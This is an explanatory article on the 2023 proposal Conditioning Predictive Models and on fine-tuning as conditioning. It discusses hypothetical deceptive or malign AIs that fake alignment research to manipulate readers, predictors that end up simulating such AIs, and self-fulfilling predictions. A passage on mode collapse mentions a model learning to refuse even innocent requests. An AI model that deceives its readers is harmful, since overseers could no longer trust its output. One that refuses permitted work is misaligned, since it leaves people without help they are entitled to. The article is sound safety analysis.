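# Conditioning Predictive Models: The 2023 Safety Proposal and Its View of Fine-Tuning

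## What did the 2023 proposal want language models to do?

Conditioning predictive models is a proposed AI safety method for getting useful work out of a large language model by using it only to predict text. A user supplies evidence about a situation, such as the title page of a report, and the model outputs what people would probably write in a world where that evidence appeared. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger, Adam Jermyn, Johannes Treutlein, Rubi Hudson and Kate Woolverton, describes the method at length. Hubinger had begun the research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, and had since moved to the AI company Anthropic. He and his co-authors called the method the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models, and they devoted much of the paper, which is more than seventy pages long, to ways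 it could go fatally wrong.

### Next-token prediction

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first pre-train it by running it over a very large text collection and adjusting it to give more probability to the tokens that actually follow. The pseudonymous researcher janus, in the essay *Simulators* (2022), illustrates this with the sentence "The answer is a question", which yields four exercises. Given "The", the network must predict "answer"; given "The answer", it must predict "is"; and so on. The penalty on each exercise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Where a text could continue in several ways, a network keeps its average penalty lowest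 by matching its probabilities to how often each continuation occurs. The pre-trained network is called a base model.

Developers make chat products by training a base model further. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue next-token training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions followed by good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's own outputs, or a second model trained on people's ratings does, and training makes the highly rated kind more probable. Hubinger and colleagues reason mostly about base models, though they hold that fine-tuning can provide evidence much as a prompt does.

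### Cameras and hidden states

Hubinger and colleagues list nine possibilities for what goes on inside a network that predicts text very well. These include a loose collection of heuristics and a deceptive agent, which has aims of its own and predicts well in training only because doing so serves them. For most of the paper, they assume the network is a predictive model of the world, meaning it outputs predictions of what it will observe next and pursues no further aim.

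Hubinger and colleagues took their picture of a predictive model from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the first technical report of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). That report starts from a system that predicts what cameras will show. In its running example, a camera watches a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a suitable screen in front of the lens, the footage looks the same as if the vault were undisturbed, so a correct prediction of the footage does not show whether the diamond is still there. The predictor may well represent the theft internally. The report's title refers to the problem of getting that information out of the predictor, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* assumes that nobody has solved it.

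Conditioning Predictive Models describes a language model as having a "camera" too, meaning the whole process that turns the world into training data. Things happen, people write about some of them, some of that writing reaches the internet, and developers scrape it, filter it and cut it into tokens. To predict this data well, a model needs some representation of what lies behind the text, such as who is writing, for whom, and what has just happened to the writer. These are hidden states, because the training data never contain them directly. The date is also a hidden state, because pre-training does not present texts in chronological order and the model has to estimate when each was written.

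Hubinger and colleagues think a capable model would probably have to represent more than the author of the text in front of it, since what people write depends heavily on their surroundings and on other people. Because each additional detail improves predictions less, they expect a good predictor to represent the writer's immediate environment closely and distant events roughly, rather than replicate the whole world.

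### Conditioning on evidence

To prompt a model, on this view, is to condition it: the user restricts its predictions to worlds in which the prompt's text turned up. The arithmetic is Bayes' rule. Before the evidence arrives, each hypothesis about the hidden states has a probability, its prior. Afterwards it has a new one, its posterior. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

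The posterior probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E equals the probability of seeing E if H were true, times the prior probability of H, divided by the overall probability of seeing E. A hypothesis becomes more probable when the evidence is more likely under it than under the alternatives, but its posterior also depends on its prior. Hubinger and colleagues imagine conditioning a model on a report that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family. A model whose training data showed that he grew up in the Bay Area might instead infer an earthquake.

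The paper's main demonstration used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI GPT-3.5 model that is now several generations old. The authors gave it only the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". Alignment is the task of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. The model wrote a general essay, beginning with the statement that, unfortunately, no single solution exists. This was a reasonable prediction, because a document with that title at the time would very probably have been such an essay. When the authors added "ARC Technical Report:" to the start of the heading, the model instead wrote an announcement of a full solution and an outline of the report that would present it.

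Invented figures show how two or three words could have such a large effect. Suppose that 100 documents share the title, of which 95 are general essays and 5 are serious attempts, and that ARC's name appears on one in a thousand of the essays but one in five of the attempts. Weighting each group by how often ARC's name appears gives 5 × 0.2 = 1 for the attempts and 95 × 0.001 = 0.095 for the essays. Including ARC's name therefore raises the probability of a serious attempt from 5 per cent to 1/1.095, or about 91 per cent.

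The demonstration is limited. It has one sample per heading, each the authors' first try, and the printed text is an introduction that promises a solution without giving one. The sample also came from a model trained with RLHF. The ARC heading did not seem to work on the base model davinci, so the effect appeared in the kind of model for which the authors were least sure that the theory holds.

A deeper limit would remain even with a perfect predictor. Hubinger and colleagues hold that prompts can supply only observation conditionals, which are conditions on things that can be observed, such as a heading or a news report that researchers have solved the problem. Whether the problem really is solved is a fact about the world that can't be observed directly. A report that solves the problem and one that merely convinces everyone could have the same heading and receive the same praise. If that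 evidence is equally likely in both cases, then by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities.

Conditioning on more observations helps exclude crude alternatives. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests conditioning on a text that stays online for days, did not first appear on 1 April, and carries cryptographically signed endorsements from researchers. This should rule out an April Fools' joke, but not an error that every endorser missed. Conditioning on the solution itself would require access to the model's latent knowledge. The paper examines how much safe and competitive work people can get from a predictor without that access.

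### Predict people, and never an AI

The plan grew out of a series of forum posts in 2022. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn discussed Hubinger's question about a prompt that introduces "Alice" as the world's best alignment researcher and shows her answering technical questions well. That evidence fits a capable and helpful researcher, but also an overconfident human who got lucky or a hostile AI that is playing along. Jermyn proposed adding 132 theorems with Alice's proofs to the prompt. This makes the lucky human much less likely but does little against the hostile AI, which could presumably prove theorems too. To make the hostile AI less likely, he proposed describing worlds in which such an AI would benefit from revealing itself, though he conceded that one that steered events subtly enough would still go undetected.

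His other idea leaves out the AI and uses a prompt describing a world that banned research on machine-learning capabilities in 2000, treats chips with more than 10,000 transistors as controlled substances and spends 2 per cent of GDP on alignment. In the year 4000 its researchers publish a textbook containing the solution, which the model has to write out. A commenter under the post called models that simulate whole worlds science fiction. The 2023 paper partly answers this objection by arguing that a predictor needs only some model of the world that it can update on observations, and that how elaborate this model is depends on how accurate its predictions are. That argument is a stronger defence of the general claim that predictors model the world than of the idea that they could simulate two thousand years of research.

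Hubinger and colleagues kept a less extravagant version of the second idea. Their basic proposal is to have a model predict the most useful things humans could write if capable people were doing difficult work in a world without powerful AI. Their usual example is alignment research, and *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, a 2022 post written under Hubinger's mentorship, defines the strategy by its aim of speeding up that research. To make AI scarce in the predicted world, a user might condition on a disaster that destroys chip factories, a collapse in AI funding, or even a nuclear war that enough researchers survive. These events need to be fairly probable by the model's estimate, because a wildly improbable condition raises the odds that a malign AI (one whose aims conflict with its readers' and that may manipulate them) produced the text.

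The plan rules out the most common way of using these models. A developer who writes "AI:" and lets the model continue gets a prediction of what an AI would write, and the predicted AI may not be safe. Predicting a helpful human has a different drawback, because users who ask will be told they are talking to a human. Hubinger and colleagues suggest having the model predict a person pretending to be an AI, or having a second model rewrite the answers. They admit that the conditions needed for a capable assistant might be unusual enough to make the model predict an unsafe AI again.

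*Conditioning Predictive Models* also leaves open whether to ask a model about the future. It would be very useful to know what will be on the Alignment Forum, a site for research discussion, in 2050. But a model whose training data stop in the present may treat a page dated 2050 as fiction written today. In informal tests, text-davinci-002 often classified newspaper excerpts as inauthentic when they had dates after 2022, though it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. The results were erratic, and the model could reject an article dated 2050 but accept it when dated 2100. Developers could train on texts in chronological order, or tag every training text with its date and web address, so that a user could set a future date as a condition. It is unclear whether they should, because the future may contain many powerful AIs whose writing nobody should read, but a question about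 the present can only produce work that someone alive now might plausibly have done.

### Reasons for hope, and a ceiling

*Conditioning Predictive Models* gives two reasons for optimism. One is that conditions can steer a predictor towards very different ends. This idea comes from janus, who argued in *Simulators* that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any objectives, at any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. janus calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis, and distinguishes the simulator from its simulacra, the characters that appear in its text. The simulator is compared to the laws of physics, which govern people and rocks alike but don't share anyone's goals. Hubinger and colleagues think the thesis is "basically right". The thesis is also a reason for concern, because a predictor of this kind has no bias towards benign characters over malign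 ones.

The other reason Conditioning Predictive Models gives is that prediction is a simple goal to instil. Any network that predicts text very well must already contain a good model of the world, whatever its goal, so the paper compares goals by how much more one would have to specify given that model. Satisfying human preferences would take a lot more. Some arbitrary long-term goal could be much simpler, and training might then favour a deceptive agent with that goal over an honest one. Predicting the next token requires almost no further specification, so the deceptive agent loses most of its advantage.

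The proposal's weak point is the "camera", the definite notion a predictor also needs of which data it is predicting, such as whatever appeared on certain websites between 2015 and 2022. This notion adds complexity, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* concedes that "do whatever gets you the most power" might be a simpler substitute for it. The paper claims only that training a predictor is the easiest known case of getting training to instil the intended goal.

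Another danger is that, if people act on its predictions, the predictor may come to favour self-fulfilling ones. For example, a forecast that a share price will fall can lead people to sell, which lowers the price. Simulation also creates two problems. The predicted people may work out that they are in a simulation, and the predictor may treat its own training data as the product of one, which would let whoever runs that simulation control its outputs.

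Even if all of this goes well, a model that predicts only people can produce only what people could. Hubinger and colleagues set the limit at tasks that some conceivable group of highly capable people could finish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, perhaps five years. Beyond that limit, the model will predict an AI author however carefully the prompt is worded, because no human could have written the text. Hubinger and colleagues therefore do not offer the method as a lasting solution. They hope that the first models powerful enough to transform society will have abilities below this limit, and that people can use those models to help align the stronger ones that follow.

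*Conditioning Predictive Models* also advises against asking for more than a given model can do, even below the ceiling. A user would test the model on a list of conditions, ordered from most to least likely, and stop when the answers no longer improve. Going further would make the model more likely to predict text written by an AI, without improving the answers.

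## Why might a predictor asked for excellent work imitate a malign AI?

A request for unusually good text gives a predictor evidence about who wrote the text. The more rarely humans produce such work, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it, and that AI may be hostile to its readers. The predictor might then answer an innocent request with its best guess at what a hostile AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues consider this a major challenge for their proposal, and much of their advice on how to condition the model is meant to avoid it.

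### From excellent work to an AI author

Hubinger and colleagues explain the inference with chess. Suppose a model has to predict who played an exceptionally strong game. In 1990 the most likely answer was a pair of outstanding humans, but by 2022, if the game was strong enough, the answer was almost certainly a computer, because machines had overtaken people. As AI systems improve at research or writing, excellent work in those fields should become evidence of an AI author too. The prior probability of an AI author also rises, because AIs write a growing share of what is online.

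The paper's own example is weak. Hubinger and colleagues gave OpenAI's text-davinci-002 the heading "The future of AI", and it wrote a bland article. When they added "This article was written by" at the end, the model continued with "an AI writer". They took this to mean that, by the end, the model gave most of its probability to an AI author. But OpenAI had fine-tuned this model, which may have biased it towards calling itself an AI. When they put the same words straight after the heading, the model continued with "Sophia", and when they repeated the original test later, they got different text. The article was mediocre, so the example shows at most the effect of a higher prior on AI authorship, not an inference from the article's quality.

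Later studies show more clearly how models attribute text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave 72 models one document at a time and asked whether a human or an AI had written the prose and which had supplied the ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy on both questions together rose from 27 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 91 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. The best models very rarely attributed human prose to an AI. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did so for only one of 9,687 English human documents.

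These models don't often attribute good human writing to an AI, even though the human documents included research proposals and expert reviews. This suggests that good writing alone isn't enough to suggest an AI. The cues given in their answers were mostly stylistic. Hedged assertions counted towards AI prose and explicitly stated morals towards AI ideas, while precise factual and technical detail counted towards human ideas. That last cue counts against the chess argument, since precise detail is usually a sign of good work. However, the argument is about work that people almost never produce, and the human documents are all things that people can write.

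To test whether dates matter, as they do in the chess comparison, Desai and colleagues also changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026. For Gemini 4 Carbon, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, this altered at most four of the 190 verdicts on either question, no more than rerunning the same prompt did. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model, changed 29 of its verdicts on the source of the ideas to AI. Opus 5.5 did sometimes cite an early date as proof of a human author, which could mislead it. It correctly judged the prose of 80.3 per cent of AI-written texts with human ideas, but only 35.4 per cent of those where it used that argument.

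Quality matters more to judgments of authorship when every candidate is an AI. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of texts, one their own and one by another model, and asked which they had written or, separately, which was better. The two sets of answers matched closely. Depending on the type of task, a model's preference for its own text accounted for 61 to 89 per cent of the variation in how well it recognised that text. Against stronger models, recognition fell below chance, as one would expect if models claim whichever text is better. The link was much weaker when models judged texts one at a time, with preference accounting for 4 to 75 per cent of the variation.

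Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found a similar habit when they asked ten models to pick which of the ten had written a text. GPT and Claude models had written 40 per cent of the texts, but they received 94.0 per cent of the guesses for texts of about 100 words and 97.7 per cent for texts of about 500 words. The guesses were barely more accurate than chance. In their written reasoning, the models often associated high quality with these "top-tier" families.

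So there is evidence that models infer an able author from good text, but hardly any that they infer an AI rather than a human. None of these studies varied the quality of a text while asking whether a human or an AI wrote it. They also asked chat models to judge who the author was, whereas Hubinger and colleagues are concerned with the author a predictor assumes, without being asked, as it continues a text.

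### From an AI author to a malign one

An AI author need not be dangerous. The danger comes from requests such as a full solution to the alignment problem, published within a year. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model might assign the highest probability to a deceptive AI having written the supposed solution to manipulate its readers. That explanation is improbable, but so is the alternative, in which researchers solve the whole problem in a year by ordinary means, and the prediction depends on which is less improbable. The deceptive AI would also have an easy task, because it would only have to publish some alignment work that would manipulate people if a predictor showed it to them today.

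A model could learn from human writing alone that a malign AI might exist and do dangerous things. It should then give some probability, however small, to the hypothesis that such an AI wrote part of its data or will write some in future. Asking for work that people would rarely produce raises this probability. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect models to start predicting malign superintelligences before any exist. They go too far in saying that the posterior should always exceed the prior. A clumsy poem in the prompt, for example, would not raise the probability, because evidence does so only if it is more likely with such an AI than without one.

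The predictor does not have to be superintelligent either. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human alignment researcher who is trying hard to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do. They argue that nobody should trust this person's advice, and that several hundred such people could threaten humanity's survival. The comparison is a good reason to distrust the output, but a weaker reason to think that reading one such text would be fatal, as the paper assumes for most of its discussion of remedies. A human-level model can only guess at a superintelligence's plan, and may guess badly.

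This argument implies that asking a model to predict the future is probably safe if misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist in that future, but dangerous if they are likely to exist. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that, without some remedy, the method would not lower the overall risk, because it would work only where things were going to turn out well anyway.

### The probability floor

Bayes' rule shows how unlikely a request can be before the malign author takes over. Let m be the model's prior probability that a malign AI already exists unnoticed. Let f be the probability that this AI would bring about the observations in the prompt, and h the probability that people would do so in a world without it. Then

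P(malign AI | prompt) = m × f / (m × f + (1 − m) × h)

Hubinger and colleagues take f to be roughly 1, because a superintelligence that knew what people would condition on could probably arrange for the world to match. If the prior for a malign AI is 1 in 10,000 (an invented figure) and people would produce the requested result with probability 1 in 100, the posterior for the malign AI is 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.009999), or about 1 per cent. If people would produce it with probability 1 in 100,000, the posterior is about 91 per cent. The posterior rises because people are much less likely to produce the result, while the prior for the malign AI stays the same.

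The two explanations are equally likely when h is about the same size as m. If a condition is less probable than m, the prior chance of a malign AI, the predictor will more often than not predict that AI's text. A condition only slightly more probable than m isn't very safe either, since a user who would accept a risk of only 1 per cent needs one about a hundred times more probable than m.

The user may not know these probabilities, which are the model's own. For example, a user might include nuclear war in a condition because they think it fairly likely, while the model, with its better understanding of international politics, assigns it a very low probability. Uncertainty about what other AI laboratories are doing could also make the model's prior on malign AI higher than the user expects.

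Splitting a large request into stages doesn't avoid the floor if each answer goes into the next prompt. With three stages that each have a human probability of 1 in 100, the combined probability is 1 in a million, and the posterior probability of a malign AI is about 99 per cent. Separate prompts avoid this because each has its own 1 per cent risk. But if the risks are independent, 100 such prompts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one malign prediction. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the risks might be correlated instead. If a model already assigns a probability close to 0 or 1 to the existence of malign AIs, it will predict a malign AI's output in all the samples or in none, and extra samples add no danger.

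### How much rests on perfect faking?

The calculation depends heavily on setting f at 1. The table keeps the prior at 1 in 10,000 and compares f = 1 with f = 0.001, where the AI would bring about the requested observations only once in a thousand cases.

| Chance that people produce the result | Posterior if the AI always fakes it | Posterior if it does so 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 0.001% |
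| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% | 1% |

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the floor falls as f falls. They also accept that many malign AIs would have no interest in fooling a predictor's users. The AI would have to want to fool them, stay hidden, and guess which observations they would put in their prompts. It's hard to see why f would be near 1 for an arbitrary prompt. A high value is easier to defend when the prompt is easy to guess, such as one for a celebrated solution to alignment, because a capable AI could publish many texts to cover the most likely prompts.

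The calculation also leaves out every explanation besides honest human work and a single malign AI, including hoaxes. Suppose a hoax would produce the observations with probability 1 in 1,000, while honest human work would do so with probability 1 in 100,000. Even if the malign AI can fake the observations perfectly, its share drops from 91 per cent to about 9, and the hoax's share is about 90. The user then probably gets a useless answer rather than a dangerous one. But a user who wants a real solution will try to exclude hoaxes, for example by adding signed endorsements from experts, and an AI that can fake anything can fake those too. If the endorsements rule out the hoax and leave the other two explanations as they were, the malign AI's share returns to 91 per cent, so the precaution against hoaxes makes a dangerous answer more likely.

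The predictor might also imitate a benign AI, which the user would be happy with. If a benign AI were as likely an author as the malign one in the last example, each would have a probability of about 48 per cent. Hubinger and colleagues consider improving those odds by conditioning on a world where all the major laboratories build AI by some safer method. The user would need to know of such a method, and could then ask why nobody simply builds the AI that way. They answer that a condition can specify more coordination and testing than the real world has, though each addition makes the condition less probable.

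The model might also explain a surprising result by assuming that something else about the world is different. Asked for unusually good alignment research today, it might infer that the field is already much further along. This would raise h, and Hubinger and colleagues note that it could limit how strange the predictions become. Nobody knows whether models would reason this way.

### What the remedies change

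Conditioning on a world with little AI progress lowers the chance that someone builds a malign AI later, but it doesn't rule out one that already exists. An unlikely condition also makes it less likely that humans did the work. Suppose a user asks for research from ten years ahead, and the model gives a 1 in 10 chance that a malign AI will arise before then and fake the result. If the chance that humans produce the research is 1 in 100, the probability that it is fake is about 92 per cent. Now suppose the user adds a report, dated tomorrow, of a disaster that stops AI development and has a probability of 1 in 100. The human explanation now requires both the disaster and the research, at a combined probability of 1 in 10,000. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that a hidden malign AI already exists and would fake both, the two explanations are equally likely. A disaster with a probability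 of 1 in 10 would reduce the risk to about 9 per cent. The best condition is therefore one that stops AI progress without being very surprising. Asking about next year instead of the next decade involves a similar tradeoff, because it leaves less time for a malign AI to appear but also less time for people to do the work.

Training a model only on text from before a certain date lowers m directly, because the model would use the probability that a malign AI existed then, which should be smaller than today's. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this gives up recent data and rules out many useful requests. Training on everything and then asking about a different past is less reliable. A model with data up to 2022 has plenty of evidence that no nuclear war took place in 2020, so it may treat a report of one as fiction or as the work of a manipulative AI.

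Removing AI-written text from the training data does not change m, but it reduces the chance that an AI's writing reaches the predicted data. Ideally, the model would learn that AIs exist but that its "camera" never records what they write. Hubinger and colleagues think any leak would prevent this, because the data would contradict the rule. Results from Desai and colleagues suggest how hard it would be to build a perfect filter. Gemini 4 Carbon recognised AI prose in 97 per cent of fully AI-written documents, but in only 81 per cent of those where an AI had written up or edited a human's ideas. Even a perfect filter might not be enough, since a malign superintelligence could persuade people to write what it wanted.

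Hubinger and colleagues also mention removing whatever information makes a condition look implausible. This would raise h, as long as the model didn't learn to predict the filtering.

Asking for an easier result also raises h, and the user doesn't need to know m or f to do it. In the invented example, the risk falls from 91 per cent to 1 per cent if the user asks for a result that people would produce once in 100 cases instead of once in 100,000. The user loses nothing if the model could not have delivered the harder result. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that users might first ask even a capable model how to condition predictive models safely, since people are more likely to make progress on that than to solve alignment outright. The user would still need reason to believe that the model was predicting a human's answer.

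The same reasoning favours vague prompts over detailed ones. In the comments on *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn summed up the advice as using the least specific condition that works, to limit the shift in probability towards a malign author. james.lucassen agreed, but wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on detailed conditions, because they might sometimes improve the answer at no extra risk. The post put the risk of a manipulative simulation at "currently very low" and recommended accepting some of it to reduce likelier dangers, such as running out of time to solve alignment. Accepting that risk is reasonable for work that people might well have produced anyway, but much harder to justify for a complete solution to alignment, where h may be smaller than m.

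## In what sense is fine-tuning a form of conditioning?

Hubinger and colleagues use "conditioning" for any procedure that produces a conditional of the pre-trained distribution, including prompting, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Describing supervised fine-tuning this way is mostly an analogy. A theorem supports the description for reinforcement learning, though real training only partly meets the theorem's conditions.

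### Supervised fine-tuning as extra evidence

A prompt has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues suggest training the model on observations that are too long to fit, in *Interactions with other approaches*, the part of the 2023 proposal on fine-tuning. Training can supply far more evidence than a prompt, and the evidence adds up quickly. Suppose a model gives a probability of 1 per cent to some kind of writer, and that kind of writer is twice as likely as anyone else to produce each training example. After ten independent examples, the odds have doubled ten times and the probability is about 91 per cent.

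According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, fine-tuning on a little more of the same sort of data used in pre-training is "likely to be basically fine", because it continues pre-training by the same method. If pre-training produced a predictor, the model should still be one after this extra training.

This argument works best for small amounts of training. Adding a few documents to a very large corpus hardly changes what a model predicts overall, but training on those documents alone can change it a lot. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that supervised training minimises a divergence from the distribution of the training set. If it goes on long enough, the model predicts text like the examples, whatever it predicted before. A Bayesian update stops at the posterior, whereas how far fine-tuning moves a model depends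 on the size and number of the training steps, and going over the same examples three times is a bit like counting each piece of evidence three times.

Hubinger and colleagues don't offer the same reassurance about training a model on its own outputs. An AI wrote those outputs, so they are evidence for an AI author. The model may also learn to predict itself, which can lead to self-fulfilling predictions. This is a problem for imitative amplification, a plan in which people break a hard question into parts, the model answers the parts, and the model is then trained on the combined answer. If the model starts predicting a malign superintelligence in one round, then in later rounds a model that predicts the outcome of the whole procedure will predict one too.

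*Conditioning Predictive Models* also excludes data selected for reasons other than how well they represent the world, since no "camera" records only the answers that raters liked. It gives the example of OpenAI's FeedME method, which fine-tunes on outputs selected for high reward, and considers this essentially the same as reinforcement learning. But this exception seems to cover most of the supervised fine-tuning used for chat products, since developers pick the examples because the answers are good. If so, "basically fine" applies mainly to training on more ordinary documents.

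### Rewards and the KL penalty

Many useful conditions don't specify any tokens. A user might want a text that readers will find cheerful, or one that contains a legal game of chess. Reinforcement learning can handle such conditions because the reward only depends on judging a text after the model has written it. Rewards can also have the same effect as a prompt. If training gives a large enough reward for each required token in its required place, almost all the texts the trained model writes will contain those tokens. In practice, the model has to produce suitable texts during training before they can be rewarded. A model will almost never open a text with the prime factors of a 300-digit number by chance, so training would have nothing to reinforce.

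Korbak, Perez and Buckley showed when training on rewards amounts to conditioning. Let π0(x) be the probability that the starting model gives to a text x, π(x) the probability that the trained model gives to it, and r(x) its reward. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model has moved:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(x) log [π(x) / π0(x)]

It is zero when the two models agree, and grows as the trained model favours texts that the starting model considered unlikely. Training then maximises the average reward minus a penalty for this movement, with the number β setting the size of the penalty:

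J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β KL(π‖π0)

Putting both terms under one sum gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) log [π(x) / (π0(x) exp(r(x)/β))]

The values of π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) need not add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(x) = π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the previous line gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Only the last term depends on the trained model. A KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best possible trained model is π*. Dymetman (2026) states the result in this form in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. The result predates RLHF. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof and notes that the result was already known in research that treats control as an inference problem.

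The formula for π* has the same structure as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior. It becomes a Bayesian update on some evidence E if the reward is β times the logarithm of the probability of E given the text:

r(x) = β log P(E | x)

In that case exp(r(x)/β) is P(E | x), and π*(x) is P(x | E). Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the best trained model is the starting model conditioned on its text being inoffensive. A commenter on the forum version, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, wrote that if the starting model predicts the world well, the penalty lets us interpret the feedback as extracting a particular conditioned distribution from it.

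Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, because the constant cancels in Z. Any reward with an upper limit therefore corresponds to some likelihood. This guarantees that one can define an event with the right probabilities, but it may not be an event that anyone would recognise. Hubinger and colleagues contrast a reward for a cat in the picture, which corresponds to an obvious condition, with a reward for pictures that people find beautiful, which could correspond to several different conditions.

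A case with three possible texts shows how the update works.

| Text | Starting probability | Reward | Best probability at β = 1 | Best probability at β = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.20 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

At β = 1, multiplying each starting probability by exp(r) gives 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74. Dividing each by their sum, 1.98, gives the fourth column. Because of the penalty, the model still writes A about a third of the time, even though A earns no reward. The distribution in the table scores 0.68 on the objective, compared with 0.40 for leaving the model unchanged and −0.30 for always writing C, which would earn the full reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 2.30.

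Halving β squares every likelihood, as if the model had seen the same evidence twice. A commenter on *Interactions with other approaches* suspected that developers use a much weaker penalty than a proper Bayesian update requires, and compared this to pretending to have seen each example 50 times. Suppose one text has a 99 per cent chance of being inoffensive and another has a 90 per cent chance. Counting that evidence once multiplies the odds of the first text over the second by 1.1, while counting it 50 times multiplies them by about 117.

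Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest asking people how likely an output is to have the desired property, and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. If that isn't possible, they recommend a bounded reward, which limits the size of the update. With rewards between 0 and 2, as in the table, training can change the relative odds of two texts by a factor of at most 7.4 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 0.5. This limit is useful when very demanding requests make a malign author more likely.

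*Conditioning Predictive Models* also discusses decision transformers, which condition on reward more directly. Such a model learns to predict a reward and then the output that earned it, so a user can fill in the reward and sample an output to match. The user can ask for a good output rather than the best imaginable one, but a careless user can just as easily enter a reward far above any in the training data. Supervised training is enough to produce a decision transformer, but Hubinger and colleagues see no particular reason to assume that this training preserves the pre-trained model's safety properties if the data differ in kind from pre-training data.

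### How close training comes to the ideal

The theorem identifies the best possible output distribution, but actual training can reach only distributions that the network can represent, and it uses a limited number of samples. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account doesn't explain every experimental result, such as the finding that average reward during RLHF rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. The ideal distributions in the table behave similarly. Average reward rises by 0.62 at a divergence of 0.34 and by 1.22 at a divergence of 1.21, so the gain doubles while the divergence more than triples. This is mildly encouraging, but it compares the best distributions at two penalties, whereas the experiments followed models during training.

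Mode collapse is a clearer departure from the theorem. A model trained by reinforcement learning often settles on one way of earning reward and stops producing equally good alternatives. For example, it might learn to avoid harm by refusing even innocent requests. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this shouldn't happen if training reached the theorem's optimum, and that it may be a sign of other, more worrying differences.

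Their explanation is that pre-training and RLHF penalise opposite mistakes. Let H be the distribution of human text and M the model's distribution. Pre-training penalises KL(H‖M), which is high when the model gives too little probability to things people write. If one treats human approval as a measure of how probable a text is under H, RLHF penalises KL(M‖H), which is high when the model writes things people wouldn't write.

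Suppose people answer a question with "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. A model that always answers "yes" has an infinite KL(H‖M) but a KL(M‖H) of 0.69. A second model gives each answer 45 per cent of the time and produces nonsense that nobody would write the other 10 per cent. Its KL(H‖M) is 0.11, but its KL(M‖H) is infinite. Both measures are zero if the model matches people exactly, so the choice between them matters only when an exact match is impossible.

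Korbak and colleagues show that without a KL penalty, the best policy is to write only the text with the highest reward, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With a pass/fail reward, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, a model that repeats one correct answer scores as well as one that produces the full variety. Dymetman proves that a KL penalty breaks this tie. As the penalty's weight, β, shrinks towards zero, the best distribution approaches the starting model conditioned on passing. In his toy example, the starting model gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18 to three correct outputs and 0.25 to each of two wrong ones. Conditioning on correctness removes the wrong outputs and doubles the probabilities of the correct ones, to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

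Weakening the penalty by lowering β brings the theoretical optimum closer to exact conditioning, but it can push a real network towards collapse, because the network probably can't represent the conditioned distribution exactly. Dymetman compares two imperfect candidates. One stays close to the conditioned distribution but is wrong 7 per cent of the time, while the other is wrong only 2 per cent of the time but puts 88 per cent of its probability on a single correct output. By his formula, the second candidate scores higher once β falls below about 0.064. His examples are very small, but his argument would explain why models trained on pass/fail rewards often get better on a single attempt while solving fewer problems over many attempts, sometimes fewer than the base model.

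Raising the KL penalty only partly prevents a model from losing diversity. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked the KL divergence between a model and its starting point in both directions. A higher β sharply reduced the direction that training penalises, but the opposite direction, which grows when the model drops answers it used to give, fell much more slowly. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical analysis of planning tasks, found that diversity keeps falling without a penalty. With one, the model keeps some of its diversity but loses accuracy in training, which is worthwhile mainly when the base model is already capable. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, an objective that the penalty counteracts but doesn't remove.

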